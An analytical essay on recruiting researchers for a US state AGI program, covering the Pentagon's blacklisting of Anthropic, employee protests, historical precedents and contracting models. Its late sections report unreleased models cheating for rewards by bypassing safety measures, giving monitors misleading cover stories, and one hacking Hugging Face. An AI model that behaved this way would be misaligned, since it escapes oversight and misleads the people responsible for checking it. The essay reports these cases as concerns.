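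In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but wanted assurances on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to fight on its own, and that Congress had written the surveillance laws without AI in mind. A promise to obey the law therefore did not meet his concern about surveillance. For example, according to legal experts cited in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026), agencies can lawfully buy Americans' personal data from brokers and have an AI system combine it, which amounts in practice to mass surveillance.

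Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the limits, since it could neither see how the Pentagon used Claude nor switch it off. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth objected to them in principle, and in January 2026 he ordered the department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract. When he met Amodei on February 24, he called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over his department.

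Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created for suppliers through whom an adversary might sabotage military systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that the company is a danger and the second that it is essential.

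Amodei answered on February 26 that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. The formal designation followed on March 3. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, had just written a memo calling Anthropic an unacceptable threat. On March 4 he sent Amodei new contract language with the comment "I think we are very close here".

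The government also kept seeking Anthropic's technology. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported that officials defended the designation in May while working out how to adopt Mythos, the company's most powerful model yet, to counter cyber threats.

### The rulings in San Francisco and Washington

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company had to sue in two courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on August 27. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for criticizing it, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its only remaining objection specific to Anthropic was that officials could not trust the company, partly because of its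 "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

In April the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other designation, weighing one company's financial losses against judicial interference in military procurement during "an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On September 25 the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas on the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail.

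Lin had found that Anthropic could not alter or disable a model once the Pentagon had it. That finding addresses the fear of deliberate sabotage but only part of Katsas's concern, because a model trained to refuse some requests can fail without anyone interfering. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this, and the Pentagon could test each new model before using it, so the military risk, though real, looks manageable.

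The Pentagon's best argument is that the government, rather than a vendor, should decide how the military lawfully uses AI. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. But his *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) objects to a vendor on which the military depends "reserv[ing] control over lawful military uses". Voters cannot remove Amodei as they can a president. This is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from another company, which Lin said it was free to do, but a much weaker reason to forbid a contractor from using Claude for work unrelated to the military.

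On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Constantin 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). Its lawyers argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The court had not acted by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to a rehearing, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that had favored the executive. In early December the request still appeared to be pending. In the meantime, the Pentagon could keep Claude out of its own systems, but Lin's ruling blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors.

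Anyone considering a job in a state AGI program could learn from the dispute that the administration would not let a model's builders limit its use. Anthropic was asking for more control than the Manhattan Project's scientists ever had. The physicists of 1943 had set terms only for their own working conditions, and nobody at Los Alamos had a contractual say over how the military would use the bomb.

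### What employees at Google and OpenAI did

In 2018 Google was helping the Pentagon with Project Maven, which used AI to analyze drone footage. Thousands of employees signed a petition against the work, and several resigned. In response, Google decided not to renew the contract and pledged not to develop AI for weapons. Amazon and Microsoft took over the work, so the Pentagon still had the technology. Google removed the pledge in February 2025.

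As Hegseth's deadline approached in February 2026, employees at Google and OpenAI published an open letter titled "We Will Not Be Divided". They asked their leaders not to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines* counted 175 signers from Google and nearly 50 from OpenAI early on. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* soon reported more than 450, almost 400 of them from Google, and TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* later reported nearly 1,000. More than 100 Google AI employees separately asked the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, for the same limits.

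OpenAI made an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the breakdown. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* explains that the Pentagon may use the company's models "for all lawful purposes", but only through the cloud, where OpenAI runs its own safety systems and can check whether anyone crosses its red lines. OpenAI did not supply models to run on devices such as drones. It accepted the wording that Anthropic had rejected and relied partly on technical controls to limit what the Pentagon could do. It is unclear whether those controls would hold if officials insisted on a lawful but objectionable use.

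Many of OpenAI's employees and customers were angry. Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologized for a deal that had looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and promised to renegotiate parts of it. But he also called it "bad for society" when companies abandon democratic norms because they dislike who is in power. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at the company, resigned. She said that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorization "deserved more deliberation than they got" (Nolan, 2026, *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*). Dean and more than 30 other employees of Google and OpenAI filed a brief supporting Anthropic in court.

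In April Google negotiated a similar contract covering classified networks. Hundreds of its AI researchers signed a letter asking its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse all classified military work. This was a broader demand than February's. They wrote that AI systems "can centralize power" and make mistakes, according to Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026). The letter had close to 600 signatures when news of the likely deal leaked and about 1,000 by early May, by one DeepMind researcher's count.

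Google signed anyway. The contract says Google's AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but legal experts told Fortune that this wording does not bind the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI added that Google must remove any technical safeguard that prevents a lawful use. Alex Turner, a DeepMind research scientist who had spent two months trying to stop the deal, called it "shameful".

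Google employees had less influence than in 2018 for several reasons. The company had closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made it harder for staff to organize. Layoffs had made people more cautious about risking their jobs. OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia had accepted similar terms, and Google's leaders could point to Anthropic as an example of what happened to companies that did not.

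The letters are fairly good evidence of which uses of AI the signers oppose, but they don't reliably show how many people would refuse to work on a state program. Google's parent company has more than 180,000 employees, most of whom do not build frontier models, and nobody has published the share of its frontier researchers who signed. Some people who agreed may not have dared to sign, and others had not heard of the letters. Very few signers are known to have resigned. Most researchers at Google and OpenAI have kept working there, whatever they think of the companies' contracts to sell the Pentagon AI for any lawful purpose.

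### China, concentrated power and the technology itself

Supporters of a crash program, including the U.S.-China Commission and Leopold Aschenbrenner, generally name China as the enemy. If the first country to build AGI gains a decisive military advantage, their argument requires only that the Chinese government would use that advantage in ways Americans could not reverse, not that China is as bad as Nazi Germany.

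Amodei also takes the danger from China seriously. Anthropic has called China a serious security threat and has sold Claude to U.S. intelligence agencies. But in a January 2026 essay, he also called for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI within democracies, to prevent "AI-enabled totalitarianism". He and Hegseth therefore disagreed less about China than about whether Americans also needed protection from their own government.

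Surveys suggest that this combination of fears is common among AI researchers. In 2019 Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 people who had published at leading machine learning conferences. The respondents had little trust in national militaries or Chinese technology companies to develop AI in the public interest, and trusted international and scientific organizations most. They came from many countries, so the survey did not measure trust in the Pentagon specifically, but the results do not suggest that researchers are eager to work for either side.

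Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. About 73 percent thought that authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations deserved substantial or extreme concern. A researcher could give that answer while thinking of Beijing, Washington or both. Depending on the question's wording, 38 to 51 percent put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 10 percent or more. Someone who believes this may still want to build AGI, but would worry about rushing it.

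Many Americans see China as a threat, but most don't want to give up safety rules to compete with it in AI. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 42 percent named China as the greatest threat to the United States, more than named any other country. In a Gallup survey for the Special Competitive Studies Project that year, 79 percent thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. But 80 percent wanted the government to keep rules for safety and data security even if they slowed development, and only 9 percent preferred to develop AI as quickly as possible with fewer rules. A president could probably win support for staying ahead of China, but would have more trouble if the program dropped precautions to do so.

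These surveys predate the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic and the rapid progress of 2026. Views inside the labs have probably shifted since then, and recent evidence suggests that more staff now worry about the technology itself.

On July 28, 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta published a one-sentence open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build tools for verifiably slowing AI development if necessary. Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* reported more than 1,290 signers. They included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, so the letter had support from some of the labs' leaders as well as their staff. Many people at the labs who would not trust the Pentagon with an autonomous weapon apparently do want the state involved in controlling AI.

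### Staff who doubt their strongest models are safe

Four months later, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be safely released. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates described models that were difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain or control in tests. Some thought researchers could fix this, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

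Her sources gave technical reasons. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for passing tests, makes the model more capable but also teaches it to cheat for rewards, sometimes by bypassing safety measures. Developers used to catch much of this cheating by reading the reasoning a model wrote out before it acted. The newest internal models write out less of their reasoning, and some have produced misleading "cover stories" for the people monitoring them. One researcher expected models smarter than their developers to "be able to trick us successfully".

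Two dozen anonymous sources cannot establish how many employees agree, and worried employees are more likely to talk to a reporter. But the companies did not dismiss the concern. OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if that put it at a disadvantage. Anthropic's alignment lead had already written in September that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe".

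A government could try to recruit these people by promising a slower, more careful program without pressure to release products. Many of them fear that executives will choose profit over safety, and a state program would not need to make a profit. But it might face as much pressure to beat China.

Secrecy would not solve the problem either. Some people at the labs want to keep future frontier models for internal use, and a state program would presumably do the same. Anthropic's spokesperson objected that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", since the company is also responsible for how it trains and uses models internally. That objection applies to a government laboratory too. A model that its developers cannot control could deceive officials at a secure site as easily as staff at a company, and fewer outsiders would be able to notice.

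### A fair comparison with 1942

The physicists of 1942 were less united than they can seem. Isidor Rabi and Lise Meitner turned down work at Los Alamos. Franco Rasetti, who had worked closely with Enrico Fermi in Rome and then emigrated to Quebec, refused on moral grounds to join the British and Canadian atomic project in 1943. There may have been others, since a physicist who quietly stayed at a university left little trace. The project was also secret, so most physicists never had a chance to sign a letter about it.

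The public had also become united only shortly before the project began. For most of 1941, a majority of Americans told Gallup that they would vote to stay out of the war. Days after Pearl Harbor, 97 percent approved of declaring war on Japan. However, most leading physicists had begun war research before the attack, while the public was still divided.

So researchers who disagree in 2026 could still unite in 2027. A Chinese attack on Taiwan, or a Chinese AI system that disabled American power stations, could persuade many of them that the threat was urgent. The Korean War helped change Hans Bethe's mind about advising the hydrogen bomb program. The United States can also still draw volunteers when people believe it is in danger.

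But the war with Iran did not have this effect on AI researchers. Google's staff organized their letter against classified work less than three weeks after the appeals court cited an active military conflict. Iran was not a rival in AI, so nobody could argue that building AGI first was the way to defeat it. A conflict with China would be a better test, though a harder one for the many researchers who have family there.

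A shock might also unite researchers around stopping or slowing AI development. Some of the most alarming incidents of 2026 involved unreleased American models, including one that hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. After a much worse incident of this kind, researchers might join a government effort to contain the technology, but they would have little reason to join one racing to build a stronger version of it.

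The most important difference from 1942 is that AI researchers disagree about the enemy. The physicists who feared the atomic bomb mostly feared that Hitler would get it first, so fear of the weapon and fear of the enemy both led them to build it. An AI researcher who fears China may want to build AGI quickly, while one who expects to lose control of AGI may think building it quickly is the main danger. Many researchers hold both fears and could reasonably decide either way.

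### How many would join, and for what purpose

No well-known survey has asked frontier researchers whether they would leave their jobs for a state AGI program. The nearest evidence comes from surveys about military projects. In 2019 Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology asked 160 American AI professionals about working on Pentagon-funded projects. Most were positive or neutral, and they were more willing if the project had a humanitarian use. In 2022 researchers at RAND reported that about a third of the software engineers they surveyed at three large Silicon Valley companies were uncomfortable with lethal uses of AI.

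If frontier researchers held similar views, a program that needed a few hundred people would have enough candidates who accepted military work in principle. But the people in these surveys did not have to give up shares, move to a secure site or stop publishing. They also answered before the Pentagon blacklisted an American AI company. Their answers are better read as an upper limit on how many would join than as a forecast.

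The program's purpose would make a large difference to recruiting. Frontier researchers have joined the British government to test models, and more than 1,290 lab employees want American help in building tools to slow AI down. Anthropic put substantial resources into securing critical software with Mythos, at no cost to its national security customers, while the Pentagon still called it a supply-chain risk. The strongest opposition is to autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. A program to keep advanced AI under control would probably attract more researchers and lab employees than one to win a race, even if both needed much the same technical work.

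A core team of 300 recruited only from the signers of "Pacing the Frontier" would need nearly one in four of them. That would be difficult, since the signers include people who do not train models and executives like Amodei who would be unlikely to leave the companies they run. The program could also recruit researchers who worry mainly about China, some of whom would never have signed. But the two groups would bring their disagreement into the laboratory, and some could quit over the first decision about whether to delay a training run for safety reasons.

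The government would also have to convince recruits that the program would keep its stated purpose. Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos partly because he no longer trusted the purpose of the bomb. A researcher who joined to keep AI under control would want protection against a change of purpose, such as limits on use written into law by Congress. Under the contract terms Hegseth demanded from Anthropic, the Pentagon would accept only limits that were written into law.

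## Contracting with whole companies instead of hiring individuals

The government could also leave AI researchers in their jobs and contract with the companies that employ them. The Manhattan Project got most of its workers this way. The Army directed the project, but the civilian staff at Los Alamos worked for the University of California, and the chemical company DuPont built and ran the plutonium reactors at Hanford, Washington.

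### The University of California and DuPont

According to Seidel's *The University of California and the Mobilization of Science for National Defense*, the Los Alamos contract was a compromise between General Groves and the scientists who would not join a military laboratory. Groves told the university's president that he had a "big problem in getting good people" because civilian scientists could choose their jobs freely.

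The university gave the scientists a familiar employer but took little part in their work. Robert Underhill, who negotiated the contract as secretary of the university's governing board, did not know what the laboratory was for. He understood that it would never have more than 250 people or spend more than $7.5 million a year. The organizers had already picked the site, the equipment and many of the staff before anyone drew up the contract. The contract therefore probably did little to attract the first recruits, but it let them keep the civilian status they had insisted on.

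Some Los Alamos recruits came as a group. At Princeton, Robert Wilson's team had been developing a way to separate uranium until early 1943, when Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley canceled the project in favor of his own method. That left them "a research team without a problem", and they signed up for Los Alamos together. Employers could also delay a recruit's arrival. The laboratory badly wanted Donald Kerst, who was perfecting a new kind of particle accelerator at the University of Illinois, but the university's president did not release him until August.

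DuPont was harder to persuade than the University of California. OSTI's *DuPont Company*, an Energy Department history, explains that in the fall of 1942 the company was already short of technical staff and had no experience with anything like a nuclear reactor. Its executives thought regular plutonium production by 1945 was unlikely. Groves told them the outcome of the war might depend on their answer, and in December they accepted.

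The government paid all of DuPont's costs plus a fee of one dollar, covered any losses and kept the patents. DuPont had refused a profit because critics had called it a "merchant of death" after the First World War. But it insisted on complete control of the work, which gave the Chicago physicists who had developed the reactor a subordinate role. Relations between the two groups were tense at first.

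DuPont could afford to work for a dollar because its ordinary business still made money, and its employees lost nothing either. Time's *How to Make a Buck* describes a later DuPont contract on the same terms, under which the government paid the salaries of DuPont's project staff. A frontier lab that put its best researchers on a one-dollar contract would have far less other income, and its employees' shares would probably lose value. The lab would need a real profit from the contract, or enough cash to replace the shares.

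Neither contractor wanted to stay after the war. DuPont asked Groves to replace it in September 1945 and refused to stay past October 1946, despite a plea from the secretary of war. The university's president said he would be "very happy" to be rid of "bomb making, plutonium, and New Mexico". Patriotism had been enough during the war, but the university kept Los Alamos in peacetime largely because Lawrence wanted the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to fund a new accelerator at Berkeley. He helped the university and the AEC reach an agreement in January 1948.

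DuPont came back in 1950, when the AEC wanted new reactors for the hydrogen bomb program. In May, while well-known physicists were refusing to work on the bomb, the company's president said it would consider the job if it had full responsibility and a letter from Truman confirming the project's importance. DuPont signed only after the Korean War had begun, so this is not a pure case of peacetime contracting. But the company was willing to discuss the project before the war, when Bethe would not even talk about developing the weapon. A chemical company could accept such a contract without needing every engineer to approve of the bomb.

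Contracting with a company did not stop its workers from leaving. According to a secret personnel report from just after the war, cited in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013), construction at Hanford lost an average of 20 percent of its workers every month, and three resigned for every one managers fired. Only 2 percent of those who resigned complained about wages, while 14 percent had found another job. DuPont could replace a carpenter within weeks, but a frontier lab that lost the people who manage its largest training runs might not find anyone comparable.

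### Apollo's contractors

The Apollo moon program of the 1960s relied on contractors even more visibly. American Spacecraft's *Gearing Up for Project Apollo* reports that NASA's staff grew from 10,000 in 1960 to 36,000 by 1966, while contractor employees on the program rose from 36,500 to 376,700 over roughly the same period. Between 80 and 90 percent of the agency's budget went to contracts. Apollo Explorer's *Apollo Expeditions to the Moon* puts the peak workforce at 390,000 people in industry, 33,000 at NASA centers and 10,000 in universities, so companies employed about nine in ten.

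Most of the people NASA needed already worked in the aerospace industry or at research universities, and contracts were almost the only way to reach them by Kennedy's deadline. Contractors' staff were also easier to cut. By 1969, the year of the first landing, the total workforce had fallen by 190,000. Apollo Explorer's *Moonport* says NASA contracted out much of the work partly to avoid having too many civil servants at the end. By mid-1970 the launch operations workforce at Kennedy Space Center was half its 1968 peak, but the center had cut only 40 of its 2,920 civil service jobs over the previous year.

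Apollo is an encouraging precedent for a state AGI program because it staffed a huge technical project at industry salaries and without total war. But the United States still had a clear rival in the Soviet Union, and it had a draft from which engineers in essential jobs could seek deferments. Aerospace companies also competed for NASA's contracts because NASA was almost the only customer for a moon rocket. An AGI program would lack that advantage because a frontier lab already has paying customers for the models its best people build, and a government contract would take those people away from that business.

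Turnover could also be a problem. Kennedy Space Center's contractors lost 14 to 25 percent of their staff each year around the time of the Moon landings. NASA could tolerate this because its contractors had many engineers with similar skills. At those rates, a core AGI team of 300 would lose 42 to 75 people a year.

### Four arrangements for a state AGI program

Proposals for a state AGI program differ in how much of a company the government would take over. It could merge the labs, coordinate them through a new agency like NASA, pay them to reach a goal, or nationalize them.

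| Arrangement | Who would employ the researchers | Their equity | Who could quit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merger under state direction | One joint company | Exchanged for shares in the joint company | Anyone, but fewer labs would be left to join |
| Apollo-style program | Their present companies, under contract to an agency | Unchanged | Anyone, including to another contractor |
| Operation Warp Speed for AI | Their present companies | Unchanged, and perhaps worth more | Anyone, as in 2026 |
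| Nationalization | The government or a state-owned company | Bought out or canceled | Anyone, perhaps with no shares to forfeit |

In the first three, the researchers would not become federal employees, so they would avoid the federal pay ceiling and the criminal law on conflicts of interest. But anyone who handled classified material would still need a clearance.

Aschenbrenner expected the leading labs to merge. A merger would do more than the Apollo or Warp Speed arrangements to recreate the scarcity of rival employers in 1943. A researcher who disliked the program could no longer leave OpenAI for Anthropic, but could still go to a startup or a lab abroad.

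Combining the companies' shares would be difficult. Anthropic's public shareholders would have to approve the deal. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, whose share price depends largely on advertising and cloud computing, so DeepMind's staff would have to exchange Alphabet stock for something much riskier or stay outside the shared equity plan. The joint company's value would depend on what the government let it sell. If the company gave up commercial products to concentrate on AGI, unvested shares might no longer give anyone a reason to stay.

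In an Apollo-style program, an agency would set the goal, divide the work among several companies and check the results, so researchers would keep their current employers. *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) and written by an Army general and a CSIS researcher, proposes something close to this. It argues that AI needs "a larger network of firms" more than "secluded cloisters of scientists", and that the Army should help build and protect data centers, speed up contracts and call up reserve engineers when construction needs extra labor.

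The proposal is sensible about buildings and security but leaves out who would direct the research. NASA had thousands of its own engineers to write specifications and judge what the contractors delivered. An AI agency would also need such people and would have to hire them on government pay. It might manage this, since the British institute has recruited people with similar skills, but the government would still have to do some recruiting itself.

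**Operation Warp Speed for AI.** In 2020 the federal government used Operation Warp Speed to speed up Covid-19 vaccines. It funded their development, paid for factories before anyone knew which vaccines would work, and ordered doses in advance. The scientists stayed at their companies. Pfizer took no federal development money, only an advance order worth almost $2 billion.

*We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (2025), a Washington Examiner opinion article by the economist and AI entrepreneur Sebastien Laye, applies the idea to an automated AI researcher that could make ten years of progress in one. The government would define the goal, set tests, fund some ambitious projects, coordinate computing power and protect the labs from spies. Laye was "certain" that this would succeed within a year, which is far too confident given that nobody had built such a system.

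Laye drew on a workshop in which six professional forecasters and five policy experts considered the government's possible roles in AI development. They doubted that the government could manage it directly, because the talent is specialized and dispersed and private companies are firmly in the lead. Laye concluded that a second Manhattan Project was not feasible. Eleven people's forecasts cannot establish that, but their reasons fit the federal hiring record.

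The Warp Speed arrangement would be the easiest for researchers to accept, and a guaranteed government customer might raise the value of their shares. But the arrangement would also give the state the least control. A government can order a vaccine because a clinical trial shows whether it works. An AGI system could pass the agreed tests and still be unreliable or unsafe, and the government would depend on the company's researchers to disclose the problem. Whether this would count as a state AGI program depends on how much officials directed the research beyond setting the goal and paying for it.

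Ackerman wants the government to nationalize the AI companies without paying their owners. Readers of Ackerman's first column mistook the proposal for a bailout, and one pointed to France's nationalizations of the 1980s, in which the state paid owners huge sums. Ackerman rejects that model and sees the Defense Production Act as the way to take control. But the act no longer lets the government requisition property, and the Constitution requires fair compensation when the government takes private property.

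A president would also need authority from Congress to seize a company. Truman seized the country's steel mills in April 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled in June that he had no power to do so, and the steelworkers went on strike the same day.

Even a lawful seizure without compensation would make retention harder. A researcher with $2 million in unvested options would lose them either way, so they would no longer be a reason to stay. Compensation could help retention if the government paid for unvested shares on their original schedule, and only to people still working there. Ordinary federal employees would come under the pay ceiling, but a state-owned corporation could avoid it. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, pays its chief executive several million dollars a year.

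### The Genesis Mission and the White House accord

The US government had adopted none of these arrangements by December 2026. Its largest AI research effort, the Genesis Mission, began with an executive order on November 24, 2025. According to *America's Genesis Mission* (Li, 2025), the order combines scientific data, supercomputers and automated laboratories from across the federal research system. The aim is to use AI to make discoveries in fields such as nuclear fusion, biotechnology and semiconductors.

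By July 2026 federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion to 278 projects, which the program chose from more than 5,000 applications (Stan, 2026, *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*). If all of the money goes to those projects, the average will be about $18 million each. That is substantial for a research group but tiny compared with the hundreds of billions of dollars that the largest technology companies spend on AI each year.

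Genesis applies AI to other sciences and spreads the money over many separate teams. It is not a state AGI program, because no central group is trying to build a system that can do most intellectual work. The number of applications suggests that scientists are glad to do AI research with government money when they can keep their jobs, but it does not show that frontier researchers would leave theirs.

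Li predicts that getting national laboratories, universities and technology companies to share their core data and intellectual property will be "a daunting task". Li works at a Chinese state think tank and so may be inclined to play down an American program, but the prediction is reasonable. A merger of the frontier labs would face a worse version of the same problem, since trained models and training methods are the labs' most valuable property. Li also points out that the administration has cut federal research funding while asking for a long-term effort.

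The second initiative, the White House accord on "Super Intelligence", leaves companies even more freedom. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia attended the White House meeting. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

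Kanchwala points out in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* that the accord creates no legally binding rules. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering turning it into regulation. Even as regulation, the accord would govern how companies supervise their own work. It would not be a state AGI program, because the government would not choose the research, own the models or employ the people who built them.

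### How many people a program needs

The Manhattan Project had 125,310 active employees at its peak in June 1944, by Wellerstein's count from the personnel report. Other accounts put the peak at about 129,000, and Atomic Archive gives 130,000. Because turnover was high, Wellerstein estimates that around half a million people worked on the bomb during the war, or one in every 250 Americans.

Most of the Manhattan Project's employees built and operated the plants that made uranium and plutonium. Los Alamos had a couple of thousand people at most, which makes it a closer comparison for Aschenbrenner's core team of a few hundred than the whole project. At its peak, the project had 418 people for every one on a team of 300. The modern equivalents of the plants are data centers, power stations and chip factories. Companies already employ the people who build and run those, so a state program could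 buy their output without recruiting them.

The few hundred researchers would also depend on many people outside the core team. Anthropic has about 5,300 employees. Some sell products that a state program would not need, but others keep thousands of chips working, prepare data and write the software that researchers use every day. A government that hired 300 researchers and left the rest behind would have to rebuild much of this support. This is a strong practical reason to contract with a whole lab, even if the government could match every individual's pay.

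### If AI does more of the research

The number of researchers a program needs could fall quickly if AI systems take over their work. In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported that AI wrote most of its production code, but that about 88 percent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. The lab had not seen its progress speed up significantly, according to the news site Decrypt.

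A month later, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a more optimistic account. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps scientists design and train its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. Faisal's *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute* (2026) reports that AI agents now control part of DeepMind's computing power and run experiments for the next Gemini model. The lab has not disclosed how large that part is, and Kavukcuoglu said full recursive self-improvement was still far away.

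These accounts are compatible if AI has helped keep progress at its usual rate while the remaining problems became harder. Kavukcuoglu also had a commercial reason to emphasize the lab's success. Either way, people were still closely involved in most of the work in late 2026.

The 88 percent figure is a poor guide to how many people DeepMind needs, because it counts the code changes that need human help, not the hours that help takes. Suppose a typical change once took an engineer ten hours, so 100 changes took 1,000 hours. If a person now spends one hour steering each of the 88 changes that need help, the total falls to 88 hours. If steering takes nine hours per change, the total is 792, a saving of only about a fifth. DeepMind's steady progress suggests either that the saving has been modest or that something else, such as computing power for experiments, is limiting the lab's progress.

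If AI development comes to need far fewer people, control of chips and models may matter more than recruiting. At present, the resignation of fifty senior researchers could keep a company from filling an order placed under the Defense Production Act. If AI agents could do most of those researchers' work, a few dozen willing employees might be enough to fill the order.

Automating AI research would help a government with access to a frontier lab much more than one that started its own. The agents that could replace missing researchers run on the labs' best models and chips. A new government laboratory without those models and chips would still need to recruit people, while its private competitors needed fewer each month. Automation therefore strengthens the case for contracting with the existing labs or taking them over.

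Relying on AI agents would also leave fewer people in a position to object as the Chicago scientists did in 1945. The program could continue after most of its human critics had left, which might appeal to an impatient official but would remove a check on bad decisions.

Some human experts would still have to judge whether the agents' work was sound and whether the agents were hiding anything. A program would probably need these experts longer than any other researchers. Many of the people best qualified to do this work are at OpenAI and Anthropic. Some of them already doubt that anyone can control the strongest models, and they would have good reason to refuse if the government wanted them to help build a stronger one quickly.
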